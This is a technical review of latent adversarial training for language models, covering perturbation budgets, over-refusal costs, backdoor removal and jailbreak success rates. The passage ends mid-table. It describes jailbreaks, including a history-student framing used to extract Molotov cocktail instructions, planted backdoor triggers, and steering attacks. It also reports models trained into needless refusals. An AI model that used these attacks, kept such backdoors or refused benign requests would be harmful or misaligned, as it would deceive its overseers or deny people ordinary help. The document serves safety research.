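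The contradiction arises only if the budget covers the whole distance between two requests. A smaller budget can still defeat a particular training method, as Sheshadri and colleagues found when they added latent attacks to an unlearning method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). RMU trains the model on texts about dangerous subjects so that its activations at one layer move toward a fixed random vector, and this keeps the dangerous content from reaching later layers. On ordinary text, RMU keeps the activations close to those of the original model. The adversary's perturbations made the dangerous text easier to predict, and the model had to unlearn the text despite them.

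The team trained the layer where RMU does its matching and the two layers before it. Attacking the middle layer gave the greatest benefit. When they attacked the earliest layer, they had to use a smaller ε, because otherwise the adversary prevented the model from unlearning. They mention this only briefly and give no measurements, but it is direct evidence that too large an ε can stop latent adversarial training from working.

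The earlier attack needed the tighter limit, even though Jermyn worried most about attacks close to the output. One plausible reason is that the layers in between can amplify a perturbation. If each layer lengthened it by half, a perturbation of length 1 would have length 2.25 two layers later. The residual stream also tends to grow with depth, so the same ε is usually a larger fraction of an earlier activation. Keeping attacks away from the output prevents the simplest way of forcing a word, but it does not make a given ε safe.

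### The argument from intrusive thoughts

Some would say that a model should behave well even in implausible internal states. People occasionally imagine pushing a stranger in front of a train, but almost none of them do it. By the same standard, a safe model should not explain how to build a bomb just because a harmful idea has appeared in its activations. Jermyn hoped that training would teach a model to recognize a rogue thought like "kill people" and not act on it. The standard is also convenient for developers, because a model that behaves well in every state within the budget also behaves well in the reachable ones, so they don't need to work out which those are.

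But someone with an intrusive thought can still judge it with the rest of their mind. They know where they are, care about the stranger and can foresee the consequences. When an adversary replaces the entire state of a bomb request with that of a cake request, the later layers have no information left about the bomb. A push at the last layer is more like someone else moving the person's arm. Jermyn accepted that a sufficiently free Surgeon, his name for the adversary, should beat even a very safe model. It is fair to expect a model to resist only if some part of its computation escapes the attack and can correct for it.

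Work on activation steering gives some idea of how well models can do this. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards unrelated concepts. When Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probabilities but steered towards body positions, it began to write about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability, although the steering continued.

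Such recoveries were rare. The model restarted and improved its answer in 3.8 per cent of steered responses, compared with less than 1 per cent for the four smaller models. The team counted only explicit restarts, so it may have missed silent recoveries. Restarts were most common at intermediate strengths. Weak steering had little effect, and strong steering made the output repetitive, leaving no coherent answer to correct.

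Most restarts probably came from reading the off-topic text rather than from detecting an abnormal internal state. Without steering, the same model given the same off-topic opening restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent under steering. It was harder to explain why the steered model stayed on topic after restarting. An on-topic opening of the same length, written without steering, helped it only about half as much as its own correction did. McKenzie and colleagues could not tell whether the correction was just more useful as context or whether an internal mechanism also contributed.

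The usual form of latent adversarial training would not reward this kind of recovery. Its loss compares the output with a prepared refusal from the first word, so a response that begins badly and then corrects itself still counts as a failure.

A model also seems to need enough layers after the injection to recognise an injected concept. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers injected concepts into the activations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. They counted a success only if the model said yes, identified the concept correctly, and detected the injection before using the word for the concept. The model succeeded most often when they injected the concept about two thirds of the way through the layers. When they injected it later, the model sometimes used the word without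 recognising that anything had been injected.

Even a model that recognises an injection may not resist it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report injected concepts. The best detected 95.5 per cent of them and raised no false alarms on undisturbed activations. But when the researchers steered five of the trained models towards wrong answers to factual questions, all five gave the intended wrong answer more often than before training, by 4 to 25 percentage points. At high steering strengths, the original models often produced gibberish, while the trained ones remained fluent and stated the wrong answer clearly. Training also raised one model's compliance with harmful requests from 1 to 23 per cent without any steering.

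These models had learned to report an injection, whereas latent adversarial training directly teaches a model to behave well despite one. The results therefore don't rule out learned resistance, but they do undermine the assumption that a model able to identify an injected thought will also refrain from acting on it.

Jermyn suggested letting the Surgeon change no more than, say, a tenth of the activations in a layer, so that the model has something left to correct with. He also wanted to limit the size of each change, and Fort's results show why limiting the number of changes is not enough. In Fort's tests, an attack on a fraction f of the numbers at each of a positions forced κfa tokens. If that holds for a 20-token request in the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model, where κ is 128, an adversary that changes a tenth of the numbers by any amount can still force 128 × 0.1 × 20, or about 256 tokens,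 which is enough for a complete harmful answer.

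## What training against a strong adversary costs the model

Even when the adversary's budget is too small to turn a harmful request's activation into a harmless one's, training against it still leaves the model less space in which to switch between refusing and answering.

### How much room the budget leaves

The activations of the earlier bomb and cake requests are a distance D apart at the attacked layer. The adversary can move the bomb request's activation anywhere within a ball of radius ε, and the model is trained to refuse throughout that ball.

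Suppose that the adversary perturbs harmless requests as well, and that the developer wants a recipe throughout a second ball of radius ε around the cake request. The balls first touch when

$$\epsilon=\frac{D}{2}$$

Let D be the distance between the activations of the bomb request and the recipe request. If the adversary can move both by up to ε, the balls of radius ε around them touch when ε = D/2. At that point, halfway between the two activations, the model would have to both refuse and answer. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the harmful requests, so the model has to give a recipe only at the recipe request's original activation. The ball around the bomb request reaches that point when ε = D.

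With a smaller budget, part of the straight line between the two activations is free of either demand. Its length is D − 2ε if the adversary perturbs both requests and D − ε if it perturbs only the harmful one. Suppose the model should refuse with a probability of 99 per cent at one end of this gap and 1 per cent at the other. The log-odds of refusal, log(p/(1 − p)), must then fall from about 4.6 to −4.6, so their average slope is 9.2 divided by the length of the gap. For D = 10, this gives:

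| ε | Gap, only harmful request perturbed | Slope | Gap, both perturbed | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 2 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.3 | None: the balls overlap | Impossible |
| 10 | 0 | Impossible | None: each ball contains the other's centre | Impossible |

Perturbing only the harmful requests doubles the budget at which the demands contradict each other, but some of the damage can then go undetected by the training loss. Suppose ε is 6 and another recipe request, absent from the training data, lies at distance 5 from the bomb request. Training teaches the model to refuse in that state, and no example teaches it otherwise. The training loss can be close to zero even though the model now refuses a legitimate request.

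D also differs from pair to pair. It is probably smallest for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so responses to these should get worse first, while answers to algebra questions may be unaffected. The total displacement can exceed ε, because Sheshadri and colleagues attack four layers at once, each with its own budget, and the changes can add up in the residual stream.

### The older debate about image classifiers

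Researchers had long argued about the same conflict in image classifiers. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved that for some tasks no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. In their example, one feature matches the correct label 95 per cent of the time, and many others are each weakly related to the label. The average of the weak features gives the right label more than 99 per cent of the time, but an adversary can reverse that average by shifting each weak feature slightly. Any classifier that is 99 per cent accurate on ordinary inputs is at most 19 per cent accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95 per cent accurate in both cases.

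*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler example, in which two classes alternate in stripes of width ε along a line. A classifier that is perfect without an attack fails everywhere under attack, because the adversary can always reach a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, so it has the lower error under attack. Similarly, an attack can't change the behaviour of a language model that refuses every request, but the model wrongly refuses harmless requests.

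In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied that the classes in real image collections are further apart than this. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference at any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the closest training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, while attacks are usually limited to a distance of 0.031. They also proved that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is correct everywhere within distance r of every image, and its output changes by at most 1/r per unit of distance. They therefore blamed the loss of accuracy on training methods. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

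This reply only works for budgets smaller than half the distance between classes. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Yang and colleagues found that the smallest distance between classes was 0.737, so the balls around the closest pair overlap once the budget ε exceeds about 0.37. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested a model with a budget of 0.4. For 87 per cent of test images, provably no change within this budget could stop the model from giving the original label. The team then altered images within the budget until people saw a different digit. On the examples they made by hand, the model agreed with people only 12 per cent of the time, because it kept giving the original label. A language model makes the same mistake if it refuses a request about cake because its activation is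 close to that of a request about bombs.

A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as classifying the images correctly. For activations, such a measure would already have to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

Adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that it improved accuracy when they had few training images, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it when they had many. Casper and colleagues found that training an image classifier against latent attacks gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness than training it against input attacks.

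### Two ways to protect ordinary behaviour

The loss on unperturbed harmless requests can take two forms. The simpler is ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to produce a good answer y to each harmless request x:

$$L_{\text{benign}}=\sum_i -\log P_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

The alternative penalises the model for moving away from its original predictions. Write θ* for the weights before training, and P(t | x) for the probability of output t after request x. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

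$$L_{\text{KL}}=\sum_i\sum_t P_{\theta^*}(t\mid x_i)\,\log\frac{P_{\theta^*}(t\mid x_i)}{P_\theta(t\mid x_i)}$$

Suppose the original model answers a cake request with a recipe 90 per cent of the time and a question about allergies 10 per cent of the time. While the model being trained still matches the original, the KL penalty is zero, but fine-tuning on the recipe gives a loss of −log 0.9, or about 0.11, and keeps pushing the model to drop the question. If adversarial training then shifts half the probability to refusals, leaving 45 per cent for the recipe and 5 per cent for the question, the KL penalty rises to log 2, or about 0.69, and pulls the model back towards both original answers.

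Sheshadri and colleagues used fine-tuning for Llama-2 and the KL penalty for Llama-3, and generally got better results with the penalty. They suggest that the penalty helps most when the harmless training answers are worse than those the model could already give. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) had earlier used a similar idea, training a robust classifier partly to match an ordinary classifier's predictions on extra inputs. But the penalty also preserves any needless refusals the original model made.

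Neither loss can resolve a true contradiction. If the adversary can make the two requests share one state, and the harmless loss has w times the weight of the refusal loss, the total is

$$-\log p-w\log(1-p)$$

where p is the probability of refusing, and all other answers count as a recipe. The minimum is at p = 1/(1 + w). With w = 7, the model refuses the cake request only one time in eight, but it also fails to refuse the attacked bomb request seven times in eight. The extra weight merely exchanges one failure for the other.

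Both losses also depend on which harmless requests the developer includes. Sheshadri and colleagues used UltraChat, a collection of general conversations. A model trained on these can stay good at conversation and still learn to refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill a computer process.

### Ability after latent attacks on Llama

Sheshadri and colleagues measured ordinary behaviour with MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and MT-Bench, which scores open-ended answers. They also had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of the harmful ones and counted how many the model answered.

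Llama-2 7B initially scored 0.464 on MMLU and 0.633 on MT-Bench, and answered 97.6 per cent of the harmless requests. Training with attacks on the token embeddings reduced these figures to 0.448, 0.622 and 94.4 per cent. Adding attacks on four deeper layers reduced the MT-Bench score further, to 0.586, but raised the share of requests answered to 96.2 per cent. Refusal training without an adversary lowered this share to 93.6 per cent, so the extra refusals on this test did not come from the latent attacks.

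In Llama-3 8B, training against the combined attacks reduced the MMLU score from 0.638 to 0.613, whereas refusal training alone left it at 0.639. The standard error over three runs was 0.009, so the loss is probably real. The MT-Bench score fell from 0.839 to 0.829, which is within the standard error. The model still answered 99.8 per cent of the harmless requests. Training against untargeted attacks reduced general performance less than training against targeted ones.

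The loss of ability was similar in their other experiments. Adding latent attacks to backdoor removal usually reduced MMLU scores by less than one percentage point. When the team made a model forget the Harry Potter books, the attacks lowered its MMLU score from 0.456 to 0.439. Limiting the attacks in a whitened space, where activations vary equally in every direction, preserved more ability but also weakened the forgetting. But the attacks reduced the side effects of another unlearning method, which raises the model's loss on dangerous texts. The model's score on AGIEval, a set of exam questions, rose from 0.302 to 0.321, and the model also forgot more.

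### CAT and CAPO

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, attack only the token embeddings. Their first method, CAT, adds three terms. With y for a refusal, ŷ for a harmful answer, and x′ and y′ for a harmless request and its answer, the loss before weighting is

$$L_{\text{CAT}}=-\log P_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log P_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log P_\theta(y'\mid x')$$

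The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, the second makes the harmful answer less likely, and the third is the fine-tuning loss on harmless data. The second term can fall without limit because it depends on the logarithm of a probability, which goes to negative infinity as the probability approaches zero. In early experiments this term tended to dominate, and when it fell too far, models stopped answering harmless requests. The team therefore set thresholds past which the first two terms have almost no effect, and used seven harmless examples for every harmful one.

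The second method, CAPO, uses no harmless data. It compares the attacked model with the original model P₀, which processes the request without a perturbation:

$$L_{\text{CAPO}}=\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{P_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{P_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{P_0(\hat y\mid x)}$$

The team set β to 0.25, so the target for h is 2. At that value, the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's is e² (about 7.4) times what it was in the original model. Increasing h further raises the loss, so training has a natural stopping point.

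To test for over-refusal, the researchers wrote 40 harmless requests, such as asking for a story or for instructions on building a bike, with the same grammar as the harmful training requests. They also tested R2D2, the defence that trains on strings found by gradient search.

| Model | Training | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | None | 69.4 | 8.14 | 97.5 |
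| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 67.3 | 7.39 | 65 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 67.2 | 7.53 | 90 |
| Gemma 2B | None | 38.9 | 5.76 | 100 |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 38.3 | 4.64 | 100 |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 37.5 | 4.58 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 54.3 | 6.74 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 50.7 | 5.81 | 100 |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 61.7 | 5.74 | 42.5 |

The Phi-3 models trained with CAT and CAPO had almost the same MMLU score, but the CAT model refused 14 of the 40 harmless requests and the CAPO model refused 4. The CAPO model was also more robust. In the PAIR attack, a second language model keeps rewriting the harmful request. PAIR succeeded against the CAT model 40 per cent of the time, as often as before adversarial training, and never against the CAPO model.

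The stopping point in CAPO's loss may explain the difference, but so may the perturbation budget, ε. The paper's list of settings gives an ε of 0.3 times the average embedding length for CAT on Phi-3 and 0.05 times for CAPO, although its main text gives 0.1. If the list is right, the CAT model, which refused more, was trained against perturbations up to six times as large.

### Why benchmark scores can hide refusals

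Phi-3 answered 97.5 per cent of the harmless requests before CAT and 65 per cent after it, but its MMLU score fell by only about two points. Xhonneux and colleagues attribute part of this gap to how researchers run such benchmarks. Chat models normally receive text in a template that separates the user's words from the model's, but researchers usually run MMLU without the template, as plain text to complete. Adversarial training can therefore make a model refuse most requests inside the template while leaving it able to answer exam questions outside it.

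On some benchmarks, the model cannot refuse. The score on ARC, a set of school science questions, depends on which of the listed answers the model assigns the highest probability, and none of those answers is a refusal.

Wording also affected whether R2D2 refused a request. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". It also answered a polite request to explain how to build a bomb. The model had learned to refuse commands partly regardless of their content, because the harmful requests in its training data were usually commands. A benchmark made up of questions would miss both the needless refusals and the failures to refuse harmful requests.

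With the chat template added to MMLU, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 questions, or about 5 per cent, compared with 57.5 per cent of the harmless commands. MMLU reveals only some of the problem because exam questions seldom look like harmful requests, so they barely test behaviour near the boundary between harmful and harmless. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) introduces ReFAT, which trains a model to refuse even after the attack removes the part of the activation associated with refusal. The paper reports that models trained this way refused at most 0.1 per cent of MMLU questions, which is weak evidence for the same reason. Its tests on harmless prompts that sound harmful are more informative.

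### Over-refusal after latent training

*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared several defences on Llama-3 8B, using 130 such prompts from the OR-Bench collection. Another language model judged the responses, and the team counted both direct and indirect refusals.

| Defence | Harmless prompts refused (%) | MMLU (%) |
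|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 62.6 |
| Refusal training | 18.6 | 62.9 |
| Optimised safety prompt (DRO) | 37.7 | 62.3 |
| Untargeted latent training | 37.2 | 63.0 |
| Targeted latent training | 44.6 | 62.2 |
| ReFAT | 29.2 | 62.4 |

Latent training roughly quadrupled the refusals but changed the MMLU score by less than half a point. With 130 prompts, the difference between targeted and untargeted training could be due to chance, but the increase over the original model is too large for that. The refusal rate after targeted training is also much higher than the 0.2 per cent of harmless requests that Llama-3 refused in the experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues. They counted refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases, which misses evasive answers, and their requests may have been easier to recognise as harmless. Differences in training may also have contributed.

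Yi and colleagues propose a method called LATPC. Its attack starts from the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests, keeps the entries that vary least from pair to pair, and subtracts them from a harmful activation. Subtracting the full difference would move the average harmful activation exactly onto the average harmless one, which is the case ε = D for those averages. Individual requests also differ in other ways, so the model can still tell many of them apart.

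The team also examined the activations of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Before training, these clustered with the activations of ordinary harmless requests. After training, they lay between those of harmless and harmful requests, and the model refused more of these prompts, as one would expect if the refusal region had grown towards the activations nearest to it.

LATPC tries to repair this with a calibration step when the model is in use. At several layers, a simple classifier estimates the probability that an activation h comes from a harmless prompt that sounds harmful, using a list of weights W and a constant b. If the estimate exceeds a small threshold P₀, the method moves h along the direction of W by the smallest amount that brings the estimate down to P₀:

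$$\tilde h=h+\frac{\operatorname{logit}(P_0)-W\cdot h-b}{\|W\|}\,\frac{W}{\|W\|},\qquad \operatorname{logit}(P_0)=\log\frac{P_0}{1-P_0}$$

The correction is itself a latent perturbation, and almost certainly no text produces the corrected state.

Calibration reduced the share of prompts that the trained Llama-3 refused from 52.3 to 36.2 per cent. In Mistral-7B, the refusal rate fell from 83.1 to 45.0 per cent, still above the 22.5 per cent measured before any adversarial training. Calibration also reduced the success rate of a strong jailbreak on Llama-3 from 67.9 to 13.8 per cent, but raised it on Mistral from 10.7 to 26.4 per cent.

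Yi and colleagues report a refusal rate of 26.2 per cent for LATPC on Llama-3 in their main comparison, but a rate ten points higher in their test of the calibration step. The higher rate matches their reported improvement of 16.1 points and would put LATPC behind ReFAT. The classifiers were trained on OR-Bench prompts, so calibration may work less well on other kinds of harmless requests.

### How much of the cost comes from the adversary

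A model can learn to refuse too much without training on unreachable states. R2D2's adversary searches for strings, so every state it produces is reachable, yet the trained model refused more than half of the harmless commands. In the comparison by Yi and colleagues, optimising a safety prompt without any latent attack led to about as many refusals as untargeted latent training.

The overlapping balls are also unlikely to explain Phi-3's refusals after CAT. In a high-dimensional space, two unrelated vectors of length 1 are usually about 1.4 apart. Even the largest budget that Xhonneux and colleagues list, 0.3, is only about a fifth of this distance, so the adversary generally can't turn one word's embedding into an unrelated word's. Training could in principle have satisfied both demands. The model may instead have learned a crude rule, such as refusing commands, or placed the boundary badly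 in the remaining space.

To separate the adversary's effect from that of fine-tuning, Xhonneux and colleagues also ran CAPO without attacks. On Gemma, this raised the score on the easier ARC questions by 9.4 points, whereas CAPO with attacks lowered it by 2.6, a difference of about 12 points due to the adversary. On Phi-3, MMLU fell by 4.1 points without attacks but by only 2.2 with them, so the adversary caused no further loss there. CAPO without attacks gave almost no protection against gradient-based jailbreaks on either model. Among Gemma models trained with various settings, those with larger attack budgets were generally more robust and had lower scores. This pattern is more direct evidence that the adversary's strength matters than a high refusal rate alone would be.

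## Which failures a weak adversary misses

An adversary can miss a real failure because its budget ε is too small, because it targets the wrong output, or because it starts from prompts too unlike the ones that cause the failure. Raising ε fixes only the first of these problems.

### A switch that the budget cannot flip

Jermyn wanted to limit how much the adversary may change each unit (a single number in the activation), and gave +5 as an example of an acceptable change. In the comments on *Latent Adversarial Training*, a reader objected that such a cap could keep the adversary from finding the failure the method was meant to find. The reader's example was the model that misbehaves when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, which might use a single unit to record whether it has seen them. Suppose this unit normally stays near 0 and jumps to 20 when the factors appear, and the model misbehaves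 only at 20. An adversary that may add at most 5 to any unit can raise this one only to about 5, which doesn't trigger the misbehavior.

For the rest of the activation, the same cap is very loose. If the layer has 4,096 units, the adversary may change every one of them by 5, which gives a perturbation of length

$$5\times\sqrt{4096}=320$$

The numbers in an activation of length 100 are typically about 1.6 in size, so the adversary could replace nearly all of them with those of an unrelated request. Jermyn also suggested changing at most a tenth of the units, but that still allows a change of length about 101. Training could therefore damage the model by requiring things it cannot do, while leaving the switch unchanged.

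The reader proposed limiting the total change instead, so that the adversary can make large changes to a few units or small changes to many. The L1 norm measures this total by adding up the sizes of all the changes. With an L1 limit of 20, the adversary can put the whole change into the switch and flip it, or spread it evenly and change each unit by only 0.005. No perturbation within the limit is longer than 20. This limit suits a signal that sits in one unit, but if the model spread the same signal evenly over all 4,096 units, flipping it would take an L1 total of 1,280. Jermyn accepted the objection and said he would like the cap to depend on the model's weights, which determine how large its activations can become.

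The adversary could also try to raise the switch indirectly, by changing the units that feed into it. Whether this works depends on the layer. Suppose the model multiplies two candidate factors and compares the product with RSA-2048, using one unit for each of the 2,048 binary digits, and the switch turns on only if every digit matches. About half the digits of a wrong product match by chance, so an adversary at this layer has to change about 1,024 units by 1 each. This change is within the cap and has a total length of only 32. An adversary acting before the multiplication would have to supply the factors themselves, unless the multiplication goes wrong on activations that no text produces. Finding suitable small changes there may be as hard as factoring the number.

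Training against a weak adversary can also move a switch out of the adversary's reach. Suppose the switch turns on at 4, where the adversary finds it. Training can lower the loss equally well by removing the bad behaviour or by raising the switch's threshold to 6. Another reader worried that training might favour bad circuits just beyond the Surgeon's ability to identify them, and the reply conceded that this can happen.

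Casper and colleagues clip the perturbed activations to the range of values in the current batch of training examples, so that attacks are less likely to reach irrelevant states. This could hide a switch completely. If each unit has its own range and no example in the batch contains the trigger, the adversary can't raise the switch at all, whatever the value of ε.

Researchers choose ε by trial. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a range of values in every experiment and kept one that worked well. This can show which value best protects against attacks the team can already run, but a switch that nobody knows about has no effect on the score used to choose ε.

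### Looking for the wrong output

Suppose a model responds to a request for bomb-making instructions with a refusal 98 per cent of the time, gibberish 1 per cent of the time and real instructions 1 per cent of the time. One perturbation raises the probability of gibberish to 98 per cent and lowers that of refusal to 1 per cent. Another does the same for the instructions. An untargeted adversary, which is optimised only to make refusal unlikely, scores −log 0.01, or about 4.6, with either perturbation, so it will produce gibberish if that is easier to reach. Training then teaches the model to refuse where it would have produced gibberish, but may leave it vulnerable to the perturbation that produces the instructions.

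This may explain the two weak spots that Sheshadri and colleagues found in Llama-3 8B after untargeted training. One was prefilling attacks, which supply the opening words of a compliant answer. The other was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) attacks, which search for a string of tokens that makes such an opening likely. Both push the model directly towards the harmful answer. But AutoPrompt, another gradient-guided search over tokens, did not show the same large gap, so the explanation is incomplete.

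The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded before training, after refusal training alone, and after training that also used targeted attacks on the embeddings and deeper layers.

| Attack | Before | Refusal training | With targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR (a second model rewrites the request) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
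| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples of compliance, combined with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Refusal training without an adversary made PAIR more successful, even though the model refused every direct request. The absolute figures depend heavily on the grader. With a different automatic grader, PAIR's success rate against the original model was 54 per cent instead of 9, but the comparisons between training methods were much the same.

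### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

Building a targeted adversary requires knowing roughly what the failure looks like. In the backdoor experiment mentioned earlier, Sheshadri and colleagues relied on that knowledge instead of the triggers. The five models came from a competition in which researchers had planted backdoors during training on human preferences. Each model normally gave harmless answers but helped with harmful requests when the prompt contained its trigger.

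The team trained the models to prefer harmless answers over harmful ones, while the adversary perturbed four layers to reverse this preference. The harmful answers came from a separate collection, not from the backdoored models. In a second version, the training prompts also contained a competition team's guesses at the trigger. The table shows safety scores for four of the backdoors, with the trigger present unless a column is labeled otherwise. Higher scores are safer.

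| Trigger | Before | Preference training | With latent attacks | Same model, no trigger | With latent attacks and guesses | Same model, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 | 3.75 | 4.05 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 | 3.38 | 3.68 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 | 0.69 | 4.07 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 | 2.97 | 3.81 |

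Latent attacks made all four models much safer when the trigger was present, but each still scored lower with the trigger than without it. The guesses closed most of the remaining gap for the first two triggers but very little of it for ILoveAppleJuice. In the fifth model, whose trigger was CalatheaOrnata, preference training alone strengthened the backdoor and resulted in a score of −12.71. Latent attacks combined with guesses raised the score to 2.43.

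Guesses did little without an adversary. In three of the five models, preference training with guesses scored within 0.4 points of preference training without them. Guesses and an adversary may have worked better together because a good guess brings the activation closer to the triggered state, so the same ε covers more of the remaining distance.

### When training strengthens a backdoor

Casper and colleagues had less success with an untargeted adversary. They planted eight backdoors in Llama-2 7B, each of which made the model respond to a keyword with a nonsensical string. They then trained the model on 10,000 examples of desirable text that contained none of the keywords, while the adversary perturbed the fourth of 32 layers to make this text less likely. The adversary could do this by making any other text more likely, so nothing in its objective favored the planted strings.

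Training with latent attacks did better than training with embedding attacks on only one of two text datasets, and both sometimes strengthened the backdoors. Training with random perturbations, which involves no adversary, sometimes strengthened them too. Text without the trigger does not directly train the model to stop responding to it.

In the Sleeper Agents experiments of 2024, Hubinger and other researchers deliberately trained deceptive language models, including one that became harmful when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), such backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training sometimes even taught the models to recognise their triggers better. This can happen when a model misbehaves at both its trigger and similar phrases, but the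 adversary finds only the similar phrases. The model can then satisfy the training by responding more narrowly to the trigger.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that latent adversarial training solves this problem. Their five models are encouraging but limited evidence, because every backdoor switched off harmlessness and the developers trained against that behaviour. An adversary optimised to elicit harmful advice might miss a backdoor that makes a model insert a security flaw into a program.

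Another way to deal with unknown triggers doesn't use a latent adversary. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing a known backdoor also removes unknown ones. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion weights from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families. Eight triggers, each consisting of three unusual words, made a model switch to French or German, write about something positive or negative, use only capitals or only lowercase letters, or say "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model for 20 steps on ordinary text. In 1 per cent of the samples, they inserted that backdoor's trigger and followed it with the normal continuation.

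In Llama-3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors for capital and small letters also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without any trigger had no such effect. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception in every model, generally surviving the removal of other backdoors with a success rate near 100 per cent. Removing one of them did weaken some of the other backdoors.

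To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much removing a backdoor changed the activations in each part of a model. Removing one backdoor tended to suppress another when both removals changed the same parts by similar amounts. Developers could therefore plant and then remove their own backdoors in the hope of also removing an attacker's. The exception matters here because the backdoors of Casper and colleagues also produced fixed strings. If such backdoors rely on separate mechanisms, training on other behaviour may not affect them.

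### How latent training reshapes refusal

Latent training can also leave a model vulnerable to a kind of perturbation it did not include. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2 7B with Casper and colleagues' method and compared its activations for harmful and harmless requests. The top two directions accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the differences, compared with about half in both the original model and one trained against embedding attacks.

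The team then removed the component of the activations along an estimated refusal direction, at every layer and token position. When they attacked each model with its own direction, the latent-trained model refused harmful requests much less often than the embedding-trained one. It also refused slightly less often than the original model, but that difference may be due to chance. The direction from the latent-trained model worked best against all three.

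A possible reason is that the training adversary made bounded changes at the fourth layer and never deleted one direction throughout the network. The result shows that training against one set of perturbations can make another kind easier to carry out. It does not show that the model is easier to jailbreak, because someone typing a prompt cannot delete a direction from the network. The experiment covered only one model and one way of estimating the direction.

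### Starting from too few kinds of prompt

After training Llama-3 8B with latent attacks, Sheshadri and colleagues tried to jailbreak it by hand. This was fairly difficult, but one approach that worked was to pose as a student of twentieth-century history asking about Molotov cocktails and how to make one. They did not optimise any part of this message against the model. Earlier research had found similar gaps in other safety-trained models, which might refuse a request in English but comply when it was translated into a less common language or rephrased in the past tense.

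Latent attacks can leave such gaps because each attack starts from the activation of a training prompt. Training then covers the regions around those activations, but the activation of a differently worded request may fall outside them. Increasing ε enlarges every region, including in directions that no rewording would move the activation. Adding more varied prompts creates new regions where the activations of real requests can fall.

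Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, tested this idea by first rewording a harmful request x and then perturbing the embeddings of the reworded version. If R(x) is the set of rewordings, the adversary can use any point in

$$\{\,r+\delta\;:\;r\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\,\}$$

The rewordings came from a list of 40 persuasion strategies. The team used them for half of the training batches and the original requests for the other half. For comparison, they trained on rewordings alone, on embedding attacks alone (the method CAT), and on a mixture in which each batch used only one of the two.

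They tested the models on 40 harmful requests, each made in seven ways, and counted a request as successful if at least one of the seven worked. To check for over-refusal, they also measured how many of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest the models answered.

| Training | Zephyr-7B, requests broken (%) | Llama-3 8B, requests broken (%) | Llama-3 8B, XSTest answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 98.0 |
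| Rewordings only | 77.5 | 70 | 84.4 |
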